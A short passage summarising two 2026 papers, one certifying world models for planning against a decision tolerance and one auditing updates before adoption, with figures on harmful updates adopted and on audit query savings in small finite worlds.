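Two recent papers address part of the problem. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) certifies a world model for planning only if no fixed action could beat the planner's choice by more than a set tolerance, after allowing for the model's error and gaps in its data. If no candidate passes, the method can collect new data where the certificate failed. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) checks updates before adopting them. In its online experiment, the system adopted 44 harmful updates without checks, 10 with checks that spread evidence evenly, and 4 with checks that concentrated on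 evidence relevant to the decision.

Sharing one audit across many comparisons can also reduce the number of queries to the real environment. In the same paper, one audit covered 200 comparisons with 664 queries, whereas a new audit for each comparison would have needed 350,400. These results come from small, finite worlds, and the paper claims no such certificate for its separate tests on AI agents. Both methods certify only the quality of decisions, so an operator would still have to redo the safety proof.
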